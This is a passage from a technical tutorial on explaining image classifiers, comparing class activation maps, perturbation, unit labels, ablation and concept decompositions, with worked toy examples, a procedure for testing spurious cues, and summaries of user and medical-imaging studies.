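If a network calculates its class score as a weighted sum of feature maps, the class activation map and the effects of removing units come from the same set of numbers. Each product w(k, c) f(k, p) is the contribution of unit k at position p, and the class score is the sum of all these products. Adding them up over the units gives the map. Adding them up over the positions gives the contribution of each unit,

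C(k) = Σₚ w(k, c) f(k, p),

which is also the amount by which the score falls when an analyst removes that unit. The map leaves out which unit supplied the points, and the list of contributions leaves out where they came from.

### Two photographs with the same map

Suppose the invented network receives a second photograph, of a forest with a little snow. The snow unit's activations are 0, 1, 0 and 3, in the same order of quarters as before. The tree unit's are 3, 0, 8 and 1, and the water unit's are 0, 2, 0 and 0. These are the weighted activations for "ski resort" in both photographs:

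| Position | Ski: snow | Ski: tree | Ski: water | Forest: snow | Forest: tree | Forest: water | Map value in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Lower left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lower right | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 8 |

The photographs differ only in the lower left quarter, where 4 points come from snow in one and from trees in the other. Their maps and class scores are identical, but removing a unit affects them differently. Without the snow unit, the ski photograph scores 0, below the rival class's 2, and loses its "ski resort" label. The forest photograph scores 4 and keeps the label. Without the tree unit, the ski photograph scores 6, while the forest photograph scores 2 and ties with the rival.

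Covering the quarters doesn't distinguish the photographs either. Any combination of covered quarters lowers both scores by the same amount, so the occlusion maps, Shapley values and deletion curves are identical. To separate the two cases by changing the image, the analyst would need to change it more selectively, such as by painting grass over the snow and leaving the trees alone.

The list of unit contributions has the opposite weakness, because it does not show where in the image each unit is active. If the activations in the upper and lower halves of the ski photograph were swapped, the contributions would still be 8, 2 and −2, and removing units would have the same effects, but the map would change to 4, 3.5, 1.5 and −1.

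The map and the list together do not determine the full table. Suppose 1 point of snow moved from the lower left to the upper left of the ski photograph, and 1 point of trees moved the other way. All the totals would stay the same. A layer with 512 units and a 14 by 14 grid has 100,352 products, but the totals give only 707 independent numbers. Claiming that the snow in the lower left mattered therefore requires looking at the product for snow at that location. A practical way to do this is to print the weighted feature maps of the few units with the largest contributions beside the class activation map.

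The analyst can also test a single product by setting one unit to zero at one position. Doing this to the snow unit at the lower left lowers the ski photograph's score by 4 points and doesn't change the forest photograph's score.

Selvaraju and colleagues propose a variant of Grad-CAM that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark the regions that count against a class. For both photographs it would give 0, 1, 0 and 0. This marks the correct quarter but shows only 1 point of opposition, because 1 point from the snow cancels half of the water's effect.

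### Where the two sums stop matching

The relation is exact only if every step after the feature maps is linear. In the original VGG-16, several fully connected layers follow the feature maps, and Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's weights as a partial linearization of these layers. Such weights can be an inaccurate measure of what a unit contributed.

Suppose a later layer subtracts 5 from the snow unit's total and replaces a negative result with zero before adding it to the class score. In the ski photograph the total is 8, so the layer adds 3 to the score. The gradient is 1, so multiplying the gradient by the activation attributes 8 points to the unit, although removing it would lower the score by only 3. In the forest photograph the total is 4, so the layer adds nothing and the gradient is 0. Because the unit's weight is its gradient, which changes between photographs, a ranking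 of units from one photograph may not hold for another.

Earlier layers cause a similar problem in almost every network. An early unit affects the score only through later units, whose filters, ReLUs and pooling steps mix its activations with those of many others. In a 200-layer ResNet, Selvaraju and colleagues saw only small changes in the Grad-CAM map between most neighbouring layers, but larger ones where the network reduces the dimensions of its feature maps. For these earlier layers, the analyst has to measure the effects of regions and units separately, and the two sets of effects need not add up to the same total.

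### One grey square, two measurements

Zeiler and Fergus compared a unit's activation with the classifier's output on the same photographs. As their grey square moved across each picture, they recorded the total activation of one unit in the last convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class. They chose the unit that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

| Photograph | What the unit responded to | What the output depended on most |
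|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car | Text on the car | A wheel |
| Dog and several other objects | Faces | The dog |

The unit and the output agreed in only one of the three cases. For the third photograph, Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses several feature maps. More generally, the two can disagree because the most active unit may have only a small weight for the class.

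An analyst who looks only at the most active unit could therefore conclude that the network recognized the car by its text. Choosing the unit whose removal lowers the score most would be better. However, the small effect of covering the text does not prove that the text was irrelevant, since the wheel alone may have been enough for the network to recognize the car.

The same experiment also tests what a unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus had reconstructed the image structure that excited each unit, and the unit's activation fell sharply when the square covered that structure. Someone who calls a unit "snow" can likewise cover the snow in the photograph under study and check whether the unit's activation falls.

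They also measured how covering affects a whole layer. In five photographs of dogs facing the camera, they covered the same part of the face, noted whether each activation rose or fell, and calculated how much these directions differed between the dogs. In the fifth layer, the disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts. Covering an eye therefore had a fairly consistent effect on the layer, although nobody had trained the network to match parts of faces. In the seventh layer, the values were 0.068 to 0.069 for the three parts and 0.073 for random ones. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers are separating breeds of dog. The comparison is only suggestive, because it used five dogs.

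### Adversarial images

Region maps and units seem to give conflicting results on adversarial images. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰ and the probability of "tiger cat" to less than 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat, and the researchers conclude that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

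Bau and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result. The attack on their ski photograph made the bed, head and sofa units more active where the picture contains no such objects.

The findings are compatible because they concern different things. A Grad-CAM map for "boxer" shows where the evidence for "boxer" lies, even if the evidence for other classes is much stronger. If an attack on the ski photograph raised the rival's score from 2 to 20 without changing the snow, tree and water units, the probability of "ski resort" would fall to 0.000006, but the map for "ski resort" would stay the same.

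We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether this happened to the dog and the cat. They imply that the score for "airliner" was about 46 points above the score for "boxer", but the same gap could come from a higher score for "airliner", a lower one for "boxer", or both. An attack can also weaken the original evidence without changing the map's appearance, since normalization hides a uniform decrease.

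Grad-CAM's robustness therefore helps an analyst locate the dog, but it doesn't help explain the answer "airliner". Explaining that answer requires at least a map for "airliner" and the class scores. The units provide more detail, because a bed unit that is highly active on a snowy slope is a specific sign that something is wrong.

### Naming the units with the largest weights

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to name the units whose weights Grad-CAM already calculates. The journal version of Grad-CAM does this with labels from network dissection. It ranks the units of a scene classifier by their weight α(k, c) and prints the names of the five highest and five lowest beside the heat map.

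For a bookstore, the highest units included "book" and "shelf", and the lowest included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". For a photograph that contained no rope but that the network wrongly labelled "rope bridge", the important units included "water" and "bridge". These names make the mistake easier to understand than a heat map alone would.

But a unit's contribution to the score depends on its activation as well as its weight. In the forest photograph, snow has a weight of 1 and trees only 0.5, although trees contribute 6 points and snow 4. Negative weights are even easier to misread. Bookstores rarely contain cars, so the "car" unit was presumably almost inactive and hardly lowered the score. Its negative weight means that the score would fall if a car appeared. In a network with a linear output, multiplying each weight by the unit's total activation would solve both problems.

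The names also depend on network dissection. In one photograph labelled "elevator door", the heat map correctly marked a door, but the text did not mention doors because the units that detect them had not reached the 5% IoU required for a label.

### Splitting a map into named concepts

Naming single units works poorly if a concept is spread over many of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, instead describe each concept as a direction, that is, a mixture of units. They proceed as follows:

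1. For each of 660 objects and parts, train a linear classifier that recognizes the concept from the activations at one position. Its weights, standardized to length 1, give the concept's direction q.
2. Write the weights of the class as a sum of concept directions plus a remainder: w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r. Add one concept at a time, always the one that leaves the smallest remainder, and allow only positive coefficients s.
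3. For a given image, multiply each part of the sum by the activations. This gives every concept a heat map and a contribution to the class score.

The heat maps of all the concepts, together with that of the remainder r (the residual), add up exactly to the class activation map. Suppose the analyst has a direction for "snowy trees" with 0.8 for the snow unit, 0.6 for the tree unit and 0 for the water unit. The best coefficient is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1, and the map of the ski photograph splits like this:

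| Position | Snowy trees | Residual | Class activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1.98 | −0.48 | 1.5 |
| Upper right | 0.88 | −1.88 | −1 |
| Lower left | 3.52 | 0.48 | 4 |
| Lower right | 3.30 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Total | 9.68 | −1.68 | 8 |

The water ends up in the residual because a "water" direction would need a negative coefficient. The method doesn't allow negative coefficients, since people find negated concepts hard to understand. A large residual can therefore contain evidence that could be named. A concept's value also depends on its direction as much as on the image. For example, "snowy trees" receives 3.52 points in the lower left of the ski photograph, although that area contains no trees.

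In a photograph that a network labelled "living room", walls contributed 24.8%, a sofa 9.3% and a table 6.25%, while the residual, which no labelled concept accounted for, was 40.2%. For a "topiary garden", hedges contributed most, at 21.0%, but the list also included "tail" and "sheep". These may reflect hedges cut into animal shapes or imprecise directions. The residual averaged 65.9% for scene classification with a ResNet-50. Zhou and colleagues note that a larger dictionary might not remove the residual, since a network may rely on features for which people have no concept.

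The decomposition is most informative when two networks disagree. One photograph, whose correct label was "recreation room", showed a table covered with playing cards. ResNet-18 labelled it "art school", with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing". VGG-16 labelled it "cafeteria", with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map". A heat map over the table would be consistent with both mistakes.

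Crowd workers judged these explanations more reasonable, on average, than those from CAM, Grad-CAM or labelled single units. This is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the network, because workers can judge them from general knowledge of the scene. One worker, for example, preferred an explanation because it listed more things usually found in a locker room. The exact sum is a better argument for the method, although it guarantees only that the arithmetic is correct. Whether the direction called "sofa" represents sofas depends on the linear classifiers, whose mean average precision (a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1) was 0.804 for ResNet-50.

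*Grad-CAM*'s weights can replace the class weights in step 2, so the method also works for networks with several final layers. Since these weights depend on the image, each image then needs its own decomposition.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) splits the class score in a similar way, but allows a concept to occupy several dimensions. It draws one map of where the concept is active and another of how much it adds to the class score. These maps can differ in shape because the class score may depend on only some of the concept's dimensions, whereas for a single unit they differ only by the unit's weight. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) looks for concept directions without an annotated dataset, and *DecomCAM* (2024) breaks the class-specific activations behind a Grad-CAM map into components.

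### Following a unit's contribution back to the pixels

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method behind the earlier woodpecker example, continues the division of the score below the last feature maps. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and passes it backwards. Each unit j divides its relevance R(j) among its inputs i in proportion to what they supplied:

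R(i ← j) = [z(i, j) / z(j)] R(j), with z(i, j) = a(i) w(i, j) and z(j) = Σᵢ z(i, j).

Here a(i) is the activation of input i, and w(i, j) is the weight that connects it to unit j. In the ski photograph, snow at the lower left supplied 4 of the 8 points, so it receives a relevance of (4/8) × 8 = 4. The first step of LRP therefore reproduces the table of weighted activations. If three units in the layer below had supplied 3, 2 and −1 to this activation, they would receive those same values as relevance, which again add up to 4. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels.

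Achtibat and colleagues obtain a map for one unit by keeping its relevance and setting that of the other units in its layer to zero before continuing. Adding up the maps of all the units gives the ordinary LRP map. The calculation takes about as long as a backward pass.

They also trace a unit's relevance to the lower units that supplied it. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, a VGG-16 unit that they call "animal on branch" received relevance from units for horizontal wood, brown knobby surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. These lower units give a better idea of what the unit combines than its label does.

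The most useful comparison of activity with use involves four units that respond to buttons. Their feature maps looked partly alike on photographs of laptops and remote controls, but their relevance differed. For "remote control", the two units for round buttons had positive relevance and a unit for typical keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. The fourth unit mattered little to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". Units with similar activations can thus have opposite effects. Neither feature maps nor labels based on overlap would reveal this, so an analyst relying on them might consider the units redundant.

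Achtibat and colleagues choose a unit's example images by how relevant the unit is to a class instead of how strongly it activates. The same unit can therefore have different examples for different classes.

LRP's weakness is that it divides the score by a rule without testing how changes affect the score. The rule can also produce very large shares when inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs supply 10 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. The shares still add up to 1, but their size reflects the small denominator more than the image. It would be sensible to also remove the most relevant units and check the class score.

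In one study, non-experts saw explanations from two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. They had to decide whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correctly reported an effect | Correctly reported no effect |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

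Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CRP was clearly the most helpful, but its users also saw example images, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from the examples and how much from the separate maps. Participants also already knew about the border, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown fault. They rated CRP as the least clear method. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did hardly better than chance.

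### Concepts found by factorization

CRAFT, another concept method, needs neither a list of concepts nor the assumption that each unit has one meaning. It looks for recurring mixtures of units in the activations for one class. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, describe the technique that it shares with two related methods, ICE and FACE. This is non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of activations A by the product of two smaller tables:

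A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W.

Each column of W is a concept, written as a mixture of units, and U gives the strength of each concept. For example, if one concept is (2, 1, 0) for the snow, tree and water units, the activations (4, 2, 0) contain it twice. If the class weights for "ski resort" are 1 for snow and 0.5 for tree, one copy of the concept adds 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 points to the class score, and two copies add 5.

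These concepts have no names, so a person has to look at examples and invent them. According to Akash and colleagues, the same concept can also mark different things in different images, such as the body of an electric guitar in one and the fretboard in another. Their own method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), starts with the names:

1. A language model lists visible features of the class, 25 by default, such as "pointy ears" for a cat.
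2. For each position in the grid, the method draws a small red circle there and lets CLIP rate how well the marked image matches each feature. The ratings form a table S.
3. It keeps S fixed in place of U and searches for the W that best reconstructs the activations, A ≈ S Wᵀ. The classifier itself remains unchanged.
4. For a new image, it keeps W fixed and estimates how strongly each named concept is present at each position.

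The researchers tested whether the concepts matter to the prediction by adding the most important ones back (insertion) and by removing them (deletion). Higher values are better in both tests.

| Method | ImageNet: insertion | ImageNet: deletion | Places365: insertion | Places365: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
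| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD did better than CRAFT on all four measures, so naming the concepts did not reduce faithfulness in this comparison. FACE still did better than LAD on deletion. It fits its concepts to the classifier's output as well as to the activations, which probably helps it find what the decision depends on, even when people have no word for it. When Akash and colleagues let LAD learn the table S instead of taking it from CLIP, the reconstructed activations still gave the right classes, but the deletion result was much worse.

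The percentages that LAD prints beside its concepts measure each concept's share in reconstructing the activations, not its share of the class score. If we treat the three units of the ski photograph as concepts, the formula gives 50% for snow, 31% for trees and 19% for water. Water therefore appears to support the label, although it lowers the class score by 2 points. Multiplying each concept by the class weights, as in interpretable basis decomposition, would show whether it raises or lowers the score.

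The names carry a similar risk, because step 3 ties every direction to one of the suggested features, even if the network has learned nothing that corresponds to that feature. Akash and colleagues argue that the reconstruction suppresses concepts that don't fit the activations. In their guitar example, "maple neck" marked the neck in every image, while FACE's leading concept moved between regions. This is good evidence of consistency for one class, but the name could still be wrong, since the concept might stand for any long, pale object.

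All these methods describe one layer at a time. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) looks for concepts in several layers and for the connections between them. It also criticizes single-filter explanations for ignoring superposition, in which overlapping sets of units store several concepts.

### The basic methods side by side

The combined methods are built from simpler parts, and their errors usually come from those parts. This table compares the four basic methods in their standard forms:

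| | Class activation map | Perturbation | Unit labels | Unit ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which positions contributed to the class score? | How does the output change when a region's content changes? | Which concept best matches the unit's strongest activations? | What does the network lose without the unit? |
| Scope | One class in one image | One class in one image | One unit across a dataset | One unit or group, for one image or for a class across a dataset |
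| Access needed | Feature maps, plus weights or gradients | Inputs and outputs, plus gradients for learned masks | Feature maps and images with marked concepts | Permission to change activations inside the network |
| Computation | One forward pass, plus part of a backward pass for Grad-CAM | Hundreds to thousands of forward passes per image | One forward pass per image in the dataset, for all units together | One run through the test images for each unit or group |
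| Intervention | None | On the image | None | On the network |
| Typical error | Different units produce the same map, or their contributions cancel | The fill adds evidence, or redundant regions hide each other's effect | The name is too broad or too narrow, or the class does not use the unit | Redundant units hide each other's effect, or zero is an unnatural value |

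## Using both to find a fault in a classifier

A classifier can do well on a test set while relying on a spurious cue, which is something with no real connection to the class, such as a logo that appears on many photographs of ski resorts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used for the X-ray. Saliency maps and unit labels can both suggest that a classifier relies on a spurious cue, but to confirm it, the analyst has to change the cue and measure the effect.

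### A procedure for testing a suspected cue

1. Make saliency maps for a large random sample of images, including both right and wrong predictions.
2. State the suspected cue as a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.
3. Add the cue to images, or remove it from them, across a whole dataset. As a control, make an unrelated change of the same size to the same images.
4. Find the units whose contribution to the class score changes with the cue but not with the control.
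5. Remove these units and repeat step 3.
6. Correct the training data or the training method, and train the network again.
7. Test the new network on images in which the cue and the class are separated.

A spurious cue produces correct answers wherever it coincides with the class, so an analyst who looks only at errors can miss it. The analyst should sample maps at random because the most striking ones may be the least typical. If the network relies on a cue in 5% of its predictions, a random sample of 60 maps has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

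Suppose many maps for "ski resort" mark the upper right corner, where a company prints its logo. The network might be using the logo, its colour or the sky behind it. A researcher can test whether the logo is responsible by pasting it into other photographs and checking whether the network labels them "ski resort".

We can add a fourth unit to the invented ski network that responds to this logo and has a weight of 3 for "ski resort". The unit was inactive in the original ski photograph, so the earlier figures still hold. If the analyst pastes the logo over the upper right quarter and the unit's activation rises to 2, the score increases from 8 to 15. A grey patch of the same size raises the score to 9, because it also hides the water. The logo itself therefore adds 6 points, whereas without the grey patch as a control the analyst would have attributed all 7 to it.

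Adebayo and colleagues measure this effect over a dataset with a "spurious score". They add the cue to images that lack it and that the network does not assign to the class in question. The score is the share of these images that the network then assigns to the class. They consider a network reliant on the cue if its score is above 0.85, and normal if it is below 0.1. Suppose the network labels 130 out of 200 photographs of other scenes "ski resort" when the logo is added, and 4 when the grey patch is added. The spurious score is 0.65 for the logo and 0.02 for the control, so the logo clearly has an effect, although it does not always decide the label.

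The analyst should also remove the logo from real ski photographs to test whether it is necessary as well as sufficient, and should record the class score along with the label.

In step 4, the analyst compares each unit's contribution between the photographs with the logo and those with the grey patch. In the example, only the fourth unit's contribution differs, by 6 points. Setting this unit to zero reduces the altered photograph's score from 15 to 9, the same score as with the grey patch. In a larger network, the analyst may have to remove a group of redundant units. The analyst should also check how well the network still recognizes ski resorts without logos, since the removed units may have had other uses.

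Removing units can sometimes repair the fault. Żukowska and colleagues' correction for words added to images, described earlier, worked in a similar way. But a network later trained on the same data can learn the cue again. A more lasting correction is to add ski photographs without the logo and other scenes with it, until the logo is equally common in both groups.

The final test also needs a balanced set of images. Suppose a test set has 100 ski photographs, 90 of them with the logo, and 100 photographs of other scenes, 5 of them with the logo. A classifier that relied only on the logo would get 185 of the 200 right, an accuracy of 92.5%. It would misclassify the 10 ski photographs without the logo and the 5 other photographs with it. If all four combinations of class and logo were equally common, its accuracy would be 50%.

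### Doctors, nurses and chocolate sauce

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. They had fine-tuned a VGG-16 on the top 250 image search results for each class. The model did well on validation images from the same source but was only 82% accurate on the test set.

The maps showed that the network often relied on the face and hairstyle. It also mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, which suggested that it was using gender. The researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. With 250 images per class, that is about 55 female doctors and 17 or 18 male nurses.

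They then added images of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and trained the network again. Its accuracy was 90% on a test set they describe as more balanced. In their examples, the new network's maps marked a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves. The old network had classified the same nurse correctly based on her face, so checking only whether its answer was right would not have revealed the fault.

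The researchers completed much of the procedure. They inspected maps for right and wrong predictions, formed a hypothesis, counted how often the cue occurred with each class, and corrected the data. They did not alter the cue, for example by covering faces and comparing the effect with covering an equal area of clothing. They also did not look for or remove units that responded to gender. The maps alone could not show whether the classifier used gender or another property of the face, such as age, so the evidence that it used gender comes mainly from the pattern of errors.

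The last step is only partly complete. It is unclear from the description whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test set. If the first test set had the same proportions as the search results, a classifier that used gender alone would score 85.5%, more than the network's 82%. That classifier would score only 50% if men and women were equally common in both classes, so the network would have to have used other evidence too. Separate accuracies for male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses would have shown how much the network depended on gender.

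The improvement could also have come partly from the new images being more varied or of better quality. A third network, trained with the same number of new images of male doctors and female nurses, would have tested this. Rebalancing is still the most likely explanation, because it addressed the specific errors the researchers had found.

In the chocolate sauce example described earlier, Fong and Vedaldi altered the suspected cue, a spoon, in one photograph. They did not count how often spoons occurred in the training data, as Selvaraju and colleagues did for their own suspected cue.

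To find out whether the class as a whole depends on spoons, an analyst could blur the spoon in every photograph of chocolate sauce and compare the effect with blurring an equal area elsewhere. Pasting spoons into photographs of other foods would test whether adding a spoon makes the network more likely to predict chocolate sauce. If the spoon matters only when sauce is also visible, the fault would be less serious than if the network labels any spoon "chocolate sauce".

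### Whether the maps help people

Someone has to notice the cue on the maps and interpret it correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues tested a simpler ability. They showed 43 crowd workers maps for photographs that contained objects of two classes, and asked which of the two classes each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM was only about 11 percentage points better than chance.

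In another study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. The workers preferred the more accurate network, but the study compared only one pair, and VGG-16 might produce neater maps for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Both studies also used Guided Grad-CAM, which fails the test with random weights, so they are weak evidence about ordinary Grad-CAM.

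Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether people can use explanations to recognize a network's errors. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering Grad-CAM and three kinds of network with built-in explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw maps for four classes without the class names and chose the correct class. They also had to pick the class that the network had predicted. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

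| Task | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the prediction to be correct | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Chose the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Chose the network's prediction out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Participants believed 67.2% of the wrong bird predictions, almost as many as the right ones. When the network was wrong, they could still identify the class it had predicted more often than the 25% expected from guessing, but they were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct species. This makes sense because a Grad-CAM map shows the evidence the network used for a class, and evidence for a wrong class can look just as convincing.

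Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, mainly when discussing networks that compare images to learned examples. The task of choosing between four classes avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50 people per study is a fairly small sample and that the tasks are far from real uses.

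The results are more favourable when people use maps to learn a general rule. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked 1,150 participants to predict a network's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images had no maps, so participants had to apply what they had learned. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps that marked conspicuous parts of the image but were unrelated to the network.

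The study used three pairs of classes, with about 240 participants for each pair. The network for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second pair consisted of two plant families that people could not easily distinguish by the shape of the leaves. The third was two species of fox that a ResNet-50 often confused. This table shows how often participants predicted the network's answer correctly, averaged over the three sessions:

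| Map during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

Grad-CAM improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves. For the leaves, SmoothGrad improved accuracy by a statistically significant 10 points, while Grad-CAM's 7-point improvement was not significant. None of the six methods in the study helped with the foxes.

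Colin and colleagues' explanation is that the maps show "where" in the image the network finds its evidence, but not "what" that evidence is. Once participants know that the network relies on the background, they can predict many of its answers from the snow. For the foxes, the maps mark similar-looking parts of both species, so participants still don't know which property of an ear or a snout matters. In support of this, the maps were less useful when the regions they marked looked more alike in the two classes. Three pairs of classes are too few to establish this relationship firmly, but it fits the earlier examples of the portraits and the woodpecker. The methods' deletion scores did not predict how useful the methods were to people.

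Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, in which people do not know what cue to look for. They showed 200 participants a classifier for dog breeds and asked how likely they would be to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. They saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions:

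- SmoothGrad maps;
- TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user specifies with example images;
- a ranking of the training images by their influence on the prediction.

Participants who saw only the predictions of a classifier that relied on a spurious cue gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw an explanation, but no warning, gave it a median of 3 for all three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two. Participants who saw the training-image ranking also gave a normal classifier a median of 3, so in this study the ranking did not help people tell a faulty classifier from a sound one.

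This is consistent with the result for huskies and wolves. The background is visible in every photograph, and a partial understanding is enough to predict some of the network's answers. To reject a classifier, people must notice the cue and decide that it is a serious fault. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion, so these methods might have done better. In the study of Concept Relevance Propagation described earlier, most Grad-CAM users recognized the effect of a black border, but they knew about the border in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation on unknown cues, and its conclusions are more optimistic about whether some of them can help.

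Together, the studies support using maps to suggest and examine hypotheses about which parts of an image a network uses to classify it, but they give little reason to trust a person's impression of whether a single prediction is right.

### Medical images

Hospital tags, scanner types and other traces of how an image was made can become spurious cues in medicine. Comparing saliency maps with regions marked by radiologists is one way to check for this, but the result can be hard to interpret. In the chest X-ray test described earlier, Grad-CAM's maps hardly overlapped with the radiologists' marks. The network might have used the wrong part of the image, or the maps might have been too coarse or wrong. Covering the marked lesion and then an equal area elsewhere would help to distinguish these cases, although the breast MRI study showed how much such tests depend on what replaces the covered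 pixels.

Adebayo and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by creating the fault themselves. Their networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. In the training images for one group, "pre-puberty", they added a hospital tag, so that a network could recognize the group by the tag. They compared maps from this network with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical. They did the same for a normal network that did not rely on the tag:

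| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps were more similar to the ideal map when the network relied on the tag, but they were also fairly similar when it did not. A radiologist who sees the hospital tag highlighted on a map could therefore suspect a fault that does not exist. This is a strong reason to alter the tag and measure the effect before drawing a conclusion. When the spurious cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the similarity was only between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps mostly failed to show the cue.

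The researchers also compared the two networks' maps for images without a tag, to see whether an analyst could notice that something was wrong. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. This is less clear for the other three methods, because a value below 0.4 means only weak similarity on the researchers' scale. However, two networks can have different maps for harmless reasons, and a hospital with only one network would have nothing to compare it with.

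In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) looked at internal units instead. They trained four networks to detect cancer in patches of mammograms from a public collection of 2,500 examinations. The training labels indicated only whether a patch contained a substantial part of a cancerous lesion. For each unit, the researchers found the patches that activated it most and highlighted the active regions, as in network dissection. Two radiologists and a medical physicist then described what they saw and judged whether it was related to breast cancer.

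The experts examined 134 units from the four networks. Many matched terms that radiologists use in their reports, including masses with spiky edges, calcifications, dense tissue and distortions of the breast's structure. Some units responded to more than one feature, such as both masses and calcifications, and others had no clear connection with cancer. One responded to the chest muscle, which did not fit any of the radiologists' categories.

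Networks learned such patterns from simple labels, which is encouraging, but the study does not show how common the patterns are. The researchers chose some units because those units' strongest patches mostly contained cancer, and they don't report what share of the units the experts could name. The three experts were among the paper's authors, and knowing the study's purpose may have influenced their descriptions.

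Wu and colleagues write that the networks use breast density to make predictions, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not test it by removing units. The chest muscle unit would be a good candidate for such a test. The unit would probably be harmless if removing it changed no predictions, but if many changed, the next step would be to check whether the muscle was visible more often in the training patches of one class.

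Neither study measured whether doctors make better diagnoses with these explanations. The HIVE results suggest that a plausible map could make a doctor more willing to accept a wrong prediction. A clinical test should therefore include cases where the network is wrong and compare doctors who see only the prediction with doctors who also see the explanation.

### What to report

Another analyst should be able to repeat the investigation from the report. For the logo in the ski example, the main entries could look like this:

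| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Architecture, version of the weights and source of the training photographs |
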